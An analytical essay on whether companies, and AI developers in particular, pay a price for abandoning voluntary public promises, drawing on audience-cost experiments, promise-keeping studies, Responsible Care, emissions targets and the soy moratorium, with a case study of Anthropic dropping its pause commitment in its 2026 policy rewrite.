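- An audience that cares about this particular promise and can hurt the company.
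- No excuse that the audience accepts. If critics notice every change but accept the company's explanation six times out of ten, p is 0.4, and the promise in the example fails.
- A future in which the company still needs people's trust.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored companies on promises they made to the American government in 2023, supports the first two items. It concludes that future commitments must be clearly defined and publicly verifiable to meaningfully influence companies.

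Because the formula multiplies its terms, a high value for one can't make up for a zero in another. If the audience does not care, L is zero, and it makes no difference how clearly the company wrote the promise or how quickly people noticed the change.

An audience may also care and still do nothing. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, looked at why some dictators can expect punishment from their own officials and others cannot. Officials may all want to remove a leader, but, much like the stag hunters, nobody wants to be the only one who tries. They also have to be able to survive the leader's fall. When Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, nearly all of them kept their posts. Saddam Hussein filled top offices with relatives and loyal associates, who had much more to lose if he fell. Outsiders must also be able to see that punishment is possible, or they will have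 no reason to believe the leader's threats.

### Who could punish an AI company?

Most customers have little reason to leave a developer that drops a pause commitment. In Klein and Leffler's model, when a company breaks its word, the customer receives the bad product. When a developer drops a pause commitment, the added risk falls mostly on other people, and the customer gets a better AI model sooner. A customer who objects may also find that its rivals never promised to pause. Customers are more likely to punish a company for breaking promises that affect them directly, such as how it handles their data.

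Investors follow companies closely and can sell their shares. Some have reason to care about trust. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. But an investor who wants the company to grow may be more upset by a pause than by a broken promise to pause. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to give up much for safety, which suggests that the company did not expect investors to reward that willingness. Investors will also have little power to replace the people in charge, since Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep largely running the company through a special class of share.

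Employees fit the conditions better. Some joined because of the commitments, they can often see whether the company is following them, and skilled researchers are hard to replace. Their difficulty is the one Weeks describes. One researcher who resigns gives up a good job and may change nothing, while a hundred who resigned together could do serious damage. Employees who own shares also stand to lose money if they hurt the company, so their fate is partly tied to that of its leaders. In a fast-growing company, many of the staff will have arrived after the promise was made and may never have relied on it. (Klein and Leffler make a similar point about new customers, who raise the gain from cheating because they have not heard about the company's past.)

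Governments can do the most harm to a company. They can investigate it, refuse to buy from it or restrict what it sells. According to Nolan, the risks that Anthropic listed for investors also include the Pentagon. An official who held off on a new rule because of a company's pledge could revive the rule if the company broke its pledge. But the rule would probably bind the company's rivals too, so the company might welcome it. Some officials also want AI to advance quickly and would not want to punish a company for dropping a promise to pause.

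None of these groups is certain to penalize a developer for abandoning an expensive pause, though they may be able to hold it to smaller promises.

### Embarrassment as a motive

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the work on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. He thinks commitments can be useful without being ironclad, because a company that has publicly called a standard part of developing AI safely will be embarrassed to fall short of it and will work hard to avoid doing so. He says that getting companies to pause voluntarily for a substantial time was never a core goal.

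A commitment can also help a company plan. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Karnofsky explained that if a developer expects its models to reach a dangerous capability in a given number of years, it can work out what protections it will need by then and give its teams enough resources to build them.

His main example of success is Anthropic's effort to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many teams that had other priorities, and he believes the company would not have got as far without something much like its policy. Everyone knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support, so anyone who put it at risk met resistance. When somebody suggested loosening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. He is unsure whether the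 goal deserved all that effort.

In this example, the audience is mostly inside the company. Colleagues are likely to notice a lapse, so p is high. The gain from neglecting the work is small compared with the gain from dropping a pause commitment, so an annoyed boss or a poor performance review may be enough to outweigh it.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was defending a change he had pushed for, so he has reason to stress what embarrassment can achieve without a threat to pause. Yet he also thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's old policy set goals for its higher capability thresholds that he saw no realistic way to meet in time without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. He felt great pressure within the company to conclude that its models had not reached those thresholds or that its safeguards would be good enough, although he does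 not think the company made any unreasonable judgments. A severe penalty can therefore tempt a company to skew its assessments, which outsiders may find harder to detect than a change to the policy's text.

He does not believe any leading developer will pause or slow down much on its own because of a policy like this. If a company made such a promise only to look good, he expects it to abandon the promise once keeping it would clearly hurt.

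## Do people and companies outside AI pay for going back on public promises?

Political scientists have spent two decades trying to measure what leaders lose by going back on their word. Most of their work concerns presidents who threaten to use force and then don't. Presidents differ from AI companies, but researchers can use experiments to compare what people think of a leader who broke a promise with what they would have thought if the same leader had never made it. That comparison is nearly impossible with a real company.

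### Presidents who back down

Tomz (2007) provided the first direct evidence in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, using experiments embedded in opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops if the invasion continued, and then sent none. The United States stays out in both versions, so any difference in approval must come from the threat.

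The empty threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% said the president had said one thing and done another. Tomz also varied the invader's strength, motives and type of government, and what America had at stake. Approval fell under a wide range of these conditions, and it fell further if the president had escalated more before backing down.

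However, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argued in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that people may give a president a lower rating for making a threat at all, as well as for being inconsistent. They called the penalty for making the threat a belligerence cost. Someone who thinks the president should never have threatened war will be unhappy whether or not he carries out the threat.

The same confusion could arise with an AI company. Suppose an investor thought a commitment to pause was foolish from the start. The investor may think less of a company that made the commitment and dropped it than of one that never made it. A survey that compared only those two companies would record a penalty for breaking the promise, although this investor would have been even less happy if the company had kept it.

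*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) attributes most of the measured penalty to leaders looking incompetent when they back down. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even after Tomz set aside the respondents who thought the president had misread the situation, 61% still objected to the inconsistency.

The basic result holds up outside the United States, though the effect looks smaller than it first did. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated Kertzer and Brutger's experiment in slightly simplified form with 14,183 people in seven democracies. Backing down lowered a leader's approval in all seven, by between 0.29 points on a seven-point scale in India and 0.91 in Germany. The average drop was 0.66, about half the 1.36 that Kertzer and Brutger found among 451 Americans. Reactions to the threat itself were less consistent and differed even in direction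 between countries.

### Breaking a promise to hold back

People may judge a developer's pause commitment differently from a president's threat to use force, because the developer is promising not to do something and the president is promising to act.

In 2014, Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both kinds of promise on 2,226 Americans recruited online (*Backing Out or Backing In?*). They used Tomz's scenario but added a president who promised to stay out of the conflict and then joined it. They also told some respondents that the president had changed course because of new information about America's interests, and that military experts agreed with the new course.

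| What the president said at first | What the president then did | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|
| The United States would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| It would send troops if the invasion continued | Sent none | 29% |
| It would send troops if the invasion continued | Sent none, because of new information | 65% |
| It would send troops if the invasion continued | Sent troops | 53% |
| The United States would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
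| The United States would stay out | Sent troops, because of new information | 51% |

Measuring the penalty for inconsistency requires comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Presidents who sent no troops did 22 points worse if they had threatened to send them, and presidents who sent troops did 12 points worse if they had promised not to.

Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why people judged the broken promise of restraint less harshly. Respondents may have taken "stay out" to mean "stay out for now", in which case joining later was hardly a reversal. They were also somewhat more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who joined the conflict had learned something new. An AI company that calls its framework a living document could benefit from both assumptions, especially because the field changes so quickly.

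The 12-point penalty may not be reliable. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in summer 2021. People again punished empty threats, but they were no less supportive of a leader who broke a promise to stay out than of one who had been consistent. This type of promise most resembles a pause commitment, and only one of the two experiments found even a modest penalty for breaking it.

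There is reason to expect more anger at an AI company, because a developer that abandons a pause mostly helps itself and exposes other people to the risk. The president in this scenario breaks a promise to stay out of a war in order to help a country under attack. None of these experiments tested a reversal that served the promise-maker's own interests, so they can't show how much difference self-interest would make.

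### How far a good reason helps

In the table, 65% approved of a president who backed down from a threat because of new information, 14 points more than approved of one who had stayed out all along. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012), which introduced this test, had also found no penalty for backing down for this reason. In that experiment, 39% approved of the president who did so and 33% approved of one who never got involved, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

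New information also raised approval of the president who broke a promise of restraint, from 41% to 51%. That was statistically indistinguishable from approval of the president who had said from the start that he might fight. Levy and colleagues then ran a follow-up to test whether the new intelligence or the experts' agreement had persuaded people. Each helped on its own, and the intelligence helped slightly more.

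*Is There a Trump Effect?* reports that presidents can reduce the penalty for a reversal by justifying it, even among people who oppose them.

These experiments probably make excuses look more effective than they are. The researchers told respondents that the president had received new information, and nobody in the story disputed it. When an AI company says it has learned something new, critics can reply that it has only learned how expensive the promise is to keep, and the public would then have to decide whom to believe.

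Still, the experiments suggest that people who believe an excuse often forgive the reversal completely. That is sensible when a company has found a real flaw in its policy. But the penalty then falls on companies that explain themselves badly, which may not be the ones acting in bad faith.

### Why the penalty is hard to find in history

If voters dislike empty threats as much as survey respondents do, some leaders should have suffered for making them. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for examples in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They focused on the cases the theory should explain most easily, such as those with a clear ultimatum.

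The clearest case was the Suez crisis. In October 1956, after Egypt had nationalised the Suez Canal, Britain and France demanded that Egypt let their troops occupy positions along it. When Egypt refused, they bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force at one end of the canal. But the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars, and within days Britain and France stopped and began to withdraw.

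British Prime Minister Anthony Eden had failed to carry out an explicit public threat. Yet shortly after the ceasefire, 53% of the British public said they agreed with how he had handled the situation. He resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

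Snyder and Borghard's explanation is that much of the British public had never wanted the ultimatum. In September, 49% had opposed issuing one and 34% had supported it, so when the government backed down, it was doing roughly what the public preferred. Eden's critics mostly attacked him for getting Britain into the conflict and for lying to Parliament about having planned it with Israel.

President Jimmy Carter lost public support during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81, after he threatened force and failed to free the American hostages. But the public had started to demand tougher action months before he made his more serious threats, so he would probably have lost support for looking weak even if he had made none. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that had opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

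They also found that leaders seldom make threats clear enough for others to tell when they have broken them. Carter, for example, warned Iran of "grave consequences". Leaders who want to back away from such a threat can say that the other side's action was not the kind they had in mind, or that they will respond later or differently.

Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid making threats they might not carry out, so the worst punishments would never appear in the historical record. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to follow through, as at Suez, and that researchers can look at what happened to them.

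The experiments and the history can both be right. People may dislike inconsistency, all else being equal, but in a real crisis they care much more about whether the policy is any good. They also have other things to think about. A survey respondent reads about the threat a minute before reading that the president abandoned it, while a voter may have missed the threat, forgotten it, or never heard how it ended. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that the mechanism requires a free press, because without one the public can't reliably find out what became of a leader's promises.

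This suggests that the reaction to an AI company dropping a pause commitment will depend mainly on how many people wanted a pause, and less on the broken promise.

### Outsiders may expect a penalty that never comes

Outsiders may believe a promise because they think the promise-maker would be punished for breaking it, whether or not that is true. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested what outsiders expect in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. In October 2025 they asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that another country was in a dispute with the United States over a U.S. military base. Some read that the country's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, while others read that the leader made no threat.

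Respondents then guessed whether the leader's own people approved. The share who thought so was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat. The drop was about the same for democracies and dictatorships, although the theory predicts a larger one in a democracy, where people can vote a leader out. Before they knew how the story ended, respondents who read about the threat were over 20 points more likely to expect an attack, so the threat was believable.

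The expected penalty of 28.6 points is larger than the 16 and 22 points that Tomz and Levy et al. found when they asked people about their own president. The questions differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that outsiders overestimate the penalty. But if they do, they will trust promises more than they should. An official who assumes that the public would always punish a company for dropping a safety commitment could be making this mistake.

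Governments may not reason this way. Snyder and Borghard found no evidence that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, considered what Eden would lose by backing down. But he was impressed by film of a huge anti-war rally in London, which suggested that the British public did not want to fight.

### Keeping a promise when nobody can punish you

So far, this section has treated promises as mattering only if someone punishes the people who break them. Economists have also studied whether people keep promises when nobody can punish them. If they do, a company's leaders might feel bound by a commitment they can change at will, even without the threat of punishment.

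Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, paired strangers for a game in which the first player could stop at once, leaving each with $5, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could either take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. A first player who got nothing could not tell whether the second player had taken the $14 or had rolled the die and been unlucky, so the second player could cheat without being found out.

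When the players could not communicate, 56% of first players trusted their partners and 44% of second players chose to roll. When the second player could send a message beforehand, the figures rose to 74% and 67%. Many of the messages contained promises, which made a difference even though they did not directly affect either player's payoff.

Charness and Dufwenberg thought guilt explained this. A promise leads the other person to expect something, and most people dislike disappointing someone who is counting on them. But people might also keep a promise because they gave their word, whatever the other person expects. The two motives are hard to separate because a promise usually creates both.

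Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by swapping partners. Two people chatted before they knew which of them would make the choice, and they often promised each other to be generous. Some choosers then got a new partner and could read that partner's earlier chat, so they knew whether someone else had promised that person generosity. The new partner did not know about the swap and expected as much as the old one did.

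Roughly three quarters of the choosers who had made a promise were generous to the person they had made it to. When someone else had made the promise, only a little over half were generous, about the same as when there had been no promise. People were keeping their own word and felt little obligation to keep a stranger's promise. If they had been trying not to disappoint people, the swap should have made no difference.

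In some circumstances, people seem more likely to keep a promise when they believe the other person expects them to. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) found this in *Promises and Expectations* by varying how much promise-makers thought their partners were relying on them.

If an AI company's leaders keep promises to avoid letting people down, they can free themselves by telling everyone not to expect too much. If they keep promises because they gave their word, the commitment may not survive a change of leadership, since a new chief executive inherits a pledge someone else made, much as Vanberg's choosers did with their new partners. Employees who want to know how far a promise binds the company might therefore ask who made it and whether that person is still in charge.

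These experiments are only weak evidence about whether a company would keep a promise to pause. The players gave up a few dollars, whereas a company might give up billions. They also decided alone, while a company's leaders decide together and can tell themselves that they have obligations to shareholders and staff too. But if people will give up $4 in a laboratory to keep their word, the same motive could still help a company keep a smaller promise, such as publishing its reports on time.

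### Industries that promised to behave

The chemical industry made a promise similar to an AI safety framework. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American industry's trade association set up a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its principles on pollution and safety, but in the early years no independent auditor checked whether they followed them, and the association did not expel members that didn't.

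King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Members did not clean up faster than non-members, and seem to have improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, so membership was a sign of a dirtier company.

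A later, more encouraging study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimated that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by more than two thirds. But the same two economists found that members' toxic pollution rose compared with that of similar plants outside the programme. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme may have helped companies do what was already in their interest. If AI is similar, safety frameworks should work better against risks that would hurt the developer directly, such as theft of its models, than against risks that fall on everyone else.

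Climate targets allow a more direct test, because they have deadlines. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. About 9% missed their targets. Another 31% stopped mentioning them, so their disclosures didn't show whether the targets had been met.

The researchers found media coverage of only three of the failures. They detected no significant stock market reaction, no drop in the companies' environmental ratings and no increase in shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet when companies first announced their targets, their press coverage and ratings had improved. They got credit for making the promise and lost nothing measurable by breaking it, which gives even an insincere company a reason to make one.

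This is much closer to what happened at Suez than to what the surveys would predict. Many people would no doubt disapprove if a researcher showed them one of these targets and then told them the company had missed it. But the targets were often years old by 2020, and a company that drops one from its reports does not announce it. The pandemic also filled the news that year.

Publicity might not have changed much. In February 2023 the oil company BP openly weakened a well-known promise, from cutting its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 to cutting it by 25%. Its shares rose by about 8% that day. Investors were clearly not inclined to punish the retreat, though the rise does not show that they welcomed it, because BP announced record annual profits and a share buyback at the same time.

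AI companies are easier to watch than a thousand companies with emissions targets, because there are only a few leading developers and some people read every version of their frameworks. Someone is therefore more likely to notice a broken promise, but noticing it doesn't give them any more power to hurt the company.

### A voluntary pledge that held

In 2006, after a campaign by Greenpeace, the main companies that buy soybeans in Brazil agreed not to buy any grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The agreement was voluntary, and for its first decade it lasted only a year or two at a time, but the companies kept renewing it.

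*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) found that in the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon came from clearing forest. By 2014 the figure was about 1%. The government was also cracking down on deforestation at the same time, so the pledge doesn't account for the whole drop. But farmers went on clearing forest illegally for other purposes while largely keeping soy off the cleared land.

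The traders' promise was simple, and satellites could show whether a field had been forest. Environmental groups helped with the monitoring. A handful of companies bought most of the crop and all of them had signed, so none had to worry much about losing business to a rival that hadn't. Farmers also had plenty of old pasture to plant on, so keeping the promise was not very expensive.

A pause commitment by a single AI developer has few of these advantages. Outsiders cannot monitor a training run by satellite, the developer's rivals have not signed, and a company that holds back its best model has no equivalent of the old pasture that soy farmers could plant instead. Even the soy agreement proved vulnerable to powerful opponents. Farmers' groups objected to it for years, and in 2025 Brazil's competition authority began investigating the traders as a suspected cartel and moved to suspend the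 agreement.

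## What did it cost Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause?

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the promise in February 2026, having never paused because of it. Most of the companies that missed their emissions targets attracted no attention, but Anthropic announced its change publicly and explained it at length. If publicly going back on a promise damages an AI company, the damage should be visible in Anthropic's case.

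### The original promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea it borrowed from the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Higher levels called for stronger protections against misuse and theft. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the level its models were reaching. (Scaling here means making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better methods.)

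Anthropic also explained what a pause would involve. If a test suggested that a model in training was close to the next level and the protections were not ready, the company would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the danger was real, training would not resume until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

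In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the excuse that rivals' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it would encourage a "race to the bottom". Under a narrow escape clause, it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as it could.

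Anthropic described the commitment to pause as perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its scaling policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies.

### How the escape clause widened

The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment but gave Anthropic more ways to avoid a pause. If the required protections were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, and it would not train an equally capable model until its security was good enough. It expected to need these stronger restrictions only rarely. Its governance commitments no longer included the promise to keep its finances ready for a pause.

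A new footnote replaced the exception for an extreme emergency. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

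This was a large change, because a rogue state on the verge of destroying the world is unlikely, whereas rivals with weaker safeguards are common in a competitive industry. Anthropic had also come close to accepting the excuse it rejected in 2023. The new version's change log, which Anthropic still reprints, describes nearly a dozen changes but not this one.

In March 2025 the company dropped a related promise to work out the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. It explained that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups. Two months later it first applied its third level of protections, ASL-3.

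### What version 3.0 changed

The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the general promise and divided the rest into what Anthropic planned to do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | No training or release of models that could cause catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | None; Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |
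| Models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | The same protections or stronger ones |
| Models that dramatically speed up AI research | At least enough security to stop governments from stealing the model | Security research, closer monitoring of the company's own work and outside review; security against governments becomes a recommendation to the industry |
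| Public information about risk | Key findings from tests of models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
| Plans for better safeguards | Standards for the next levels, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific goals that are not binding |

Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, its system for staff to report breaches anonymously, and its yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that worked better and cost no more, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so. GovAI stressed that the company had not lowered any protection already in place, but Anthropic did give up an obligation to add stronger ones later.

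Anthropic has updated the policy four times since then without restoring the commitment. In April, after questions from readers, it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. Anthropic acknowledged that it already had this freedom, which a company with no policy would also have.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused while rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made the same case to *TIME* magazine and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

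The escape clause already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival appeared, so it could have waited. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation had "not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had considered waiting, but he thought that teams would struggle with two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around whatever would make the risk very low. He also feared that if Anthropic invoked the clause at the last moment, other companies would conclude that they could scrap a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

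The new text brings the escape clause forward and also broadens it. Mowshowitz pointed out that the old clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent protections, whereas the new one allows Anthropic to cross the threshold first.

The company also found its thresholds hard to apply. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence to show governments, but the evidence was uncertain and the political climate favoured speed.

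Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements for its highest safety levels on its own. RAND, a research institute, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable government hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky gave two further reasons. One, mentioned earlier, was the pressure to conclude that models had not reached the thresholds. Anthropic's later behaviour fits this explanation. In November 2026, when crossing the AI research threshold no longer required a pause, Anthropic announced that its models had crossed it. But the models had also improved a great deal by then, so Anthropic might have made the same announcement under the old rules.

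His other reason was that a company can commit to the wrong thing. Under the old policy, Anthropic put a lot of effort into preventing the theft of model weights, and he worries that this drew attention away from ordinary security work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. This is a good argument for letting a company revise its list of safeguards, but a weaker one for dropping the promise to stop when the safeguards are inadequate, since the company could change the list and keep the promise.

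### The critics' reasons

Many critics accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected that Anthropic had benefited from making a firm promise and then treated it as provisional.

The critics' best-known evidence is an exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted. Someone had complained that the first policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear", pointed to the sentence in bold type and said he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". After the rewrite, critics cited this as proof that staff had presented the first policy as binding. Hubinger replied that he had only been saying what the policy's conditions were, and had never said that the company would not change them. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by becoming regulation. Since that now looked very unlikely,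 he thought people should put less faith in the approach.

His defence is a fair reading of his words, because the policy did state its conditions. But someone who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will do, and that depends in large part on the company's power to rewrite those conditions.

There is other evidence against Anthropic besides that exchange. Oliver Habryka, whose argument about changeable promises appeared earlier, says that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The conversations were private, so outsiders have to take his word for them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, broadly supports his account. Thomas thought Hubinger's comment was a poor example, but conceded that the first policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be.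 He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Because Thomas favours the new policy, his admission is better evidence than an opponent's accusation.

Critics also said that Anthropic had the right to adjust the policy's details but used it to remove the core. Anthropic's 2023 text supports this criticism, since it described most expected updates as "incremental", such as adding a new level or slightly changing its tests. Karnofsky thinks the change was in keeping with a living document, and says he would always have expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. The word "most" leaves room for his view, but a reader in 2023 would have had little reason to expect Anthropic to drop its central promise.

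Accounts differ on how far outsiders relied on the commitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider binding rules. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but said it was intended to make binding rules more likely by showing that they could work. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it.

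So there is good evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to rely on the promise, but much less evidence of what those people did as a result. That makes it hard to say what they lost.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

GovAI viewed the rewrite rather negatively at first, but more positively after closer study. It saw three choices for a company that could not meet its own requirements. Anthropic could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else. GovAI preferred the last, and thought the Risk Reports and the Roadmap made up for some of what Anthropic had removed.

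GovAI still objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and choose what to leave out of its reports. It said Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. It also said that if Anthropic believed only collective action would work, it should have been pushing harder for regulation. Finally, GovAI worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

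GovAI was less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If many informed readers shared that doubt, Anthropic had less trust to lose than its bold promise would suggest.

### Looking for the damage

Nobody can measure the audience cost directly, because that would require observing an Anthropic that never promised to pause. The best available evidence is what people said they were reacting to and whether they did anything about it.

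Journalists noticed the change at once. *TIME* reported that Anthropic was dropping the "central pledge" of its safety policy, and *The Wall Street Journal* said it was dialling back its safety commitments. According to Mowshowitz, almost all mainstream coverage described the change this way.

The clearest damage was to trust among people who work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic now had "no commitments, only statements of intent". When Thomas described the company as committed to the new reporting rules, Habryka objected to the word and suggested "intending". One of Mowshowitz's readers wrote that he no longer took anything the company published at face value. GovAI reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments.

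These reactions come from people who cared enough to write, and nobody appears to have surveyed the field. Some had little trust left. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Others were still angry that Anthropic had built some of the most capable models in the world after, as they understood it, assuring them that it would not push the technology forward. The rewrite confirmed what they already thought. A few approved of the rewrite. Thomas thought the new policy was a substantial improvement, but felt something like grief for the spirit of the old one.

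No public figures show whether fewer people applied to Anthropic or turned down its offers after February. Mowshowitz's long collection of reactions names no one who resigned or refused a job because of the rewrite. Some people may have done so unnoticed, since few candidates announce why they did not apply.

There is no sign that Anthropic lost customers or revenue by dropping the commitment. Neither Mowshowitz nor GovAI mentions a customer who left, and most customers had no reason to, as argued in an earlier section. Anthropic's sales were growing so fast in 2026 that a small loss would not have been noticeable.

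**Investment.** There is no visible loss here either. By the autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The company may once have attracted some investors who cared about safety, but when Ó hÉigeartaigh raised that possibility, Thomas declined to discuss fundraising.

No government is known to have penalised Anthropic for the rewrite. Karnofsky thought officials might conclude from it that companies' statements about safety can't be trusted, or that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation. He believed there was truth in both. If officials decide that regulation is needed, Anthropic could eventually face stricter rules, though so would its rivals.

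### The dispute with the defence department

In the same week as the rewrite, Anthropic was in a much more public conflict with the US defence department, which wanted it to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the government moved to stop federal agencies from using the company's products.

A comparison of Anthropic's sales, job applications or standing in Washington before and after that week would measure the combined effect of both events. The dispute probably hurt the company with the government and helped it with some of the people the rewrite had disappointed. Even Mowshowitz, while criticising the broken promise, gave Anthropic credit for standing up for what it believed. The dispute may have won back some of the goodwill Anthropic lost over the rewrite, which would make the rewrite look less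 damaging than it was.

We can partly separate the consequences of the rewrite from those of the dispute over military use by looking at the reasons people gave. The headlines about abandoned pledges and the arguments over the word "commitment" were about the rewrite. The government retaliated over Anthropic's limits on military use, so the retaliation should not count as a penalty for dropping the pause commitment. If anything, it shows that a government can punish a company for refusing to abandon a restriction. Keeping those limits had far heavier consequences for Anthropic that week than dropping the commitment did.

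### Was withdrawal nearly free?

The evidence from customers, investors and governments favours the critics who say Anthropic lost little by dropping the commitment. Those groups have the most power over Anthropic, and none of them visibly used it. The people who did object could do little more than think less of the company. Anthropic also kept much of what it had gained from the promise, including the staff it had recruited and its influence on other companies and on legislation. It says the old policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and helped inform laws in California, New York and Europe.

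People who think dropping the commitment hurt Anthropic, however, can point to how hard it worked to make the change. Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a year before it appeared, and he rejects the idea that the company can revise its promises whenever it likes. Anthropic also published a long justification and added new duties to report on itself, though a short notice would have been enough if nobody had cared about the old promise.

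The timing supports the same conclusion. Suppose the leaders thought there was an even chance that the promise would one day force a pause, and that dropping it early would lose them 10 units of trust. Since they might never have to drop it, waiting would be the better choice unless a last-minute withdrawal would lose them more than 20. They acted early, which suggests they expected a late reversal to look much worse, and Karnofsky says so. But he also says the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, which would have been a reason to hurry even if nobody outside the company had minded.

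The year of internal effort and the bad press did hurt Anthropic, but much less than a pause that might have lasted for years would have. A penalty can be large enough to make a company explain why it dropped a commitment but far too small to make it keep the commitment.

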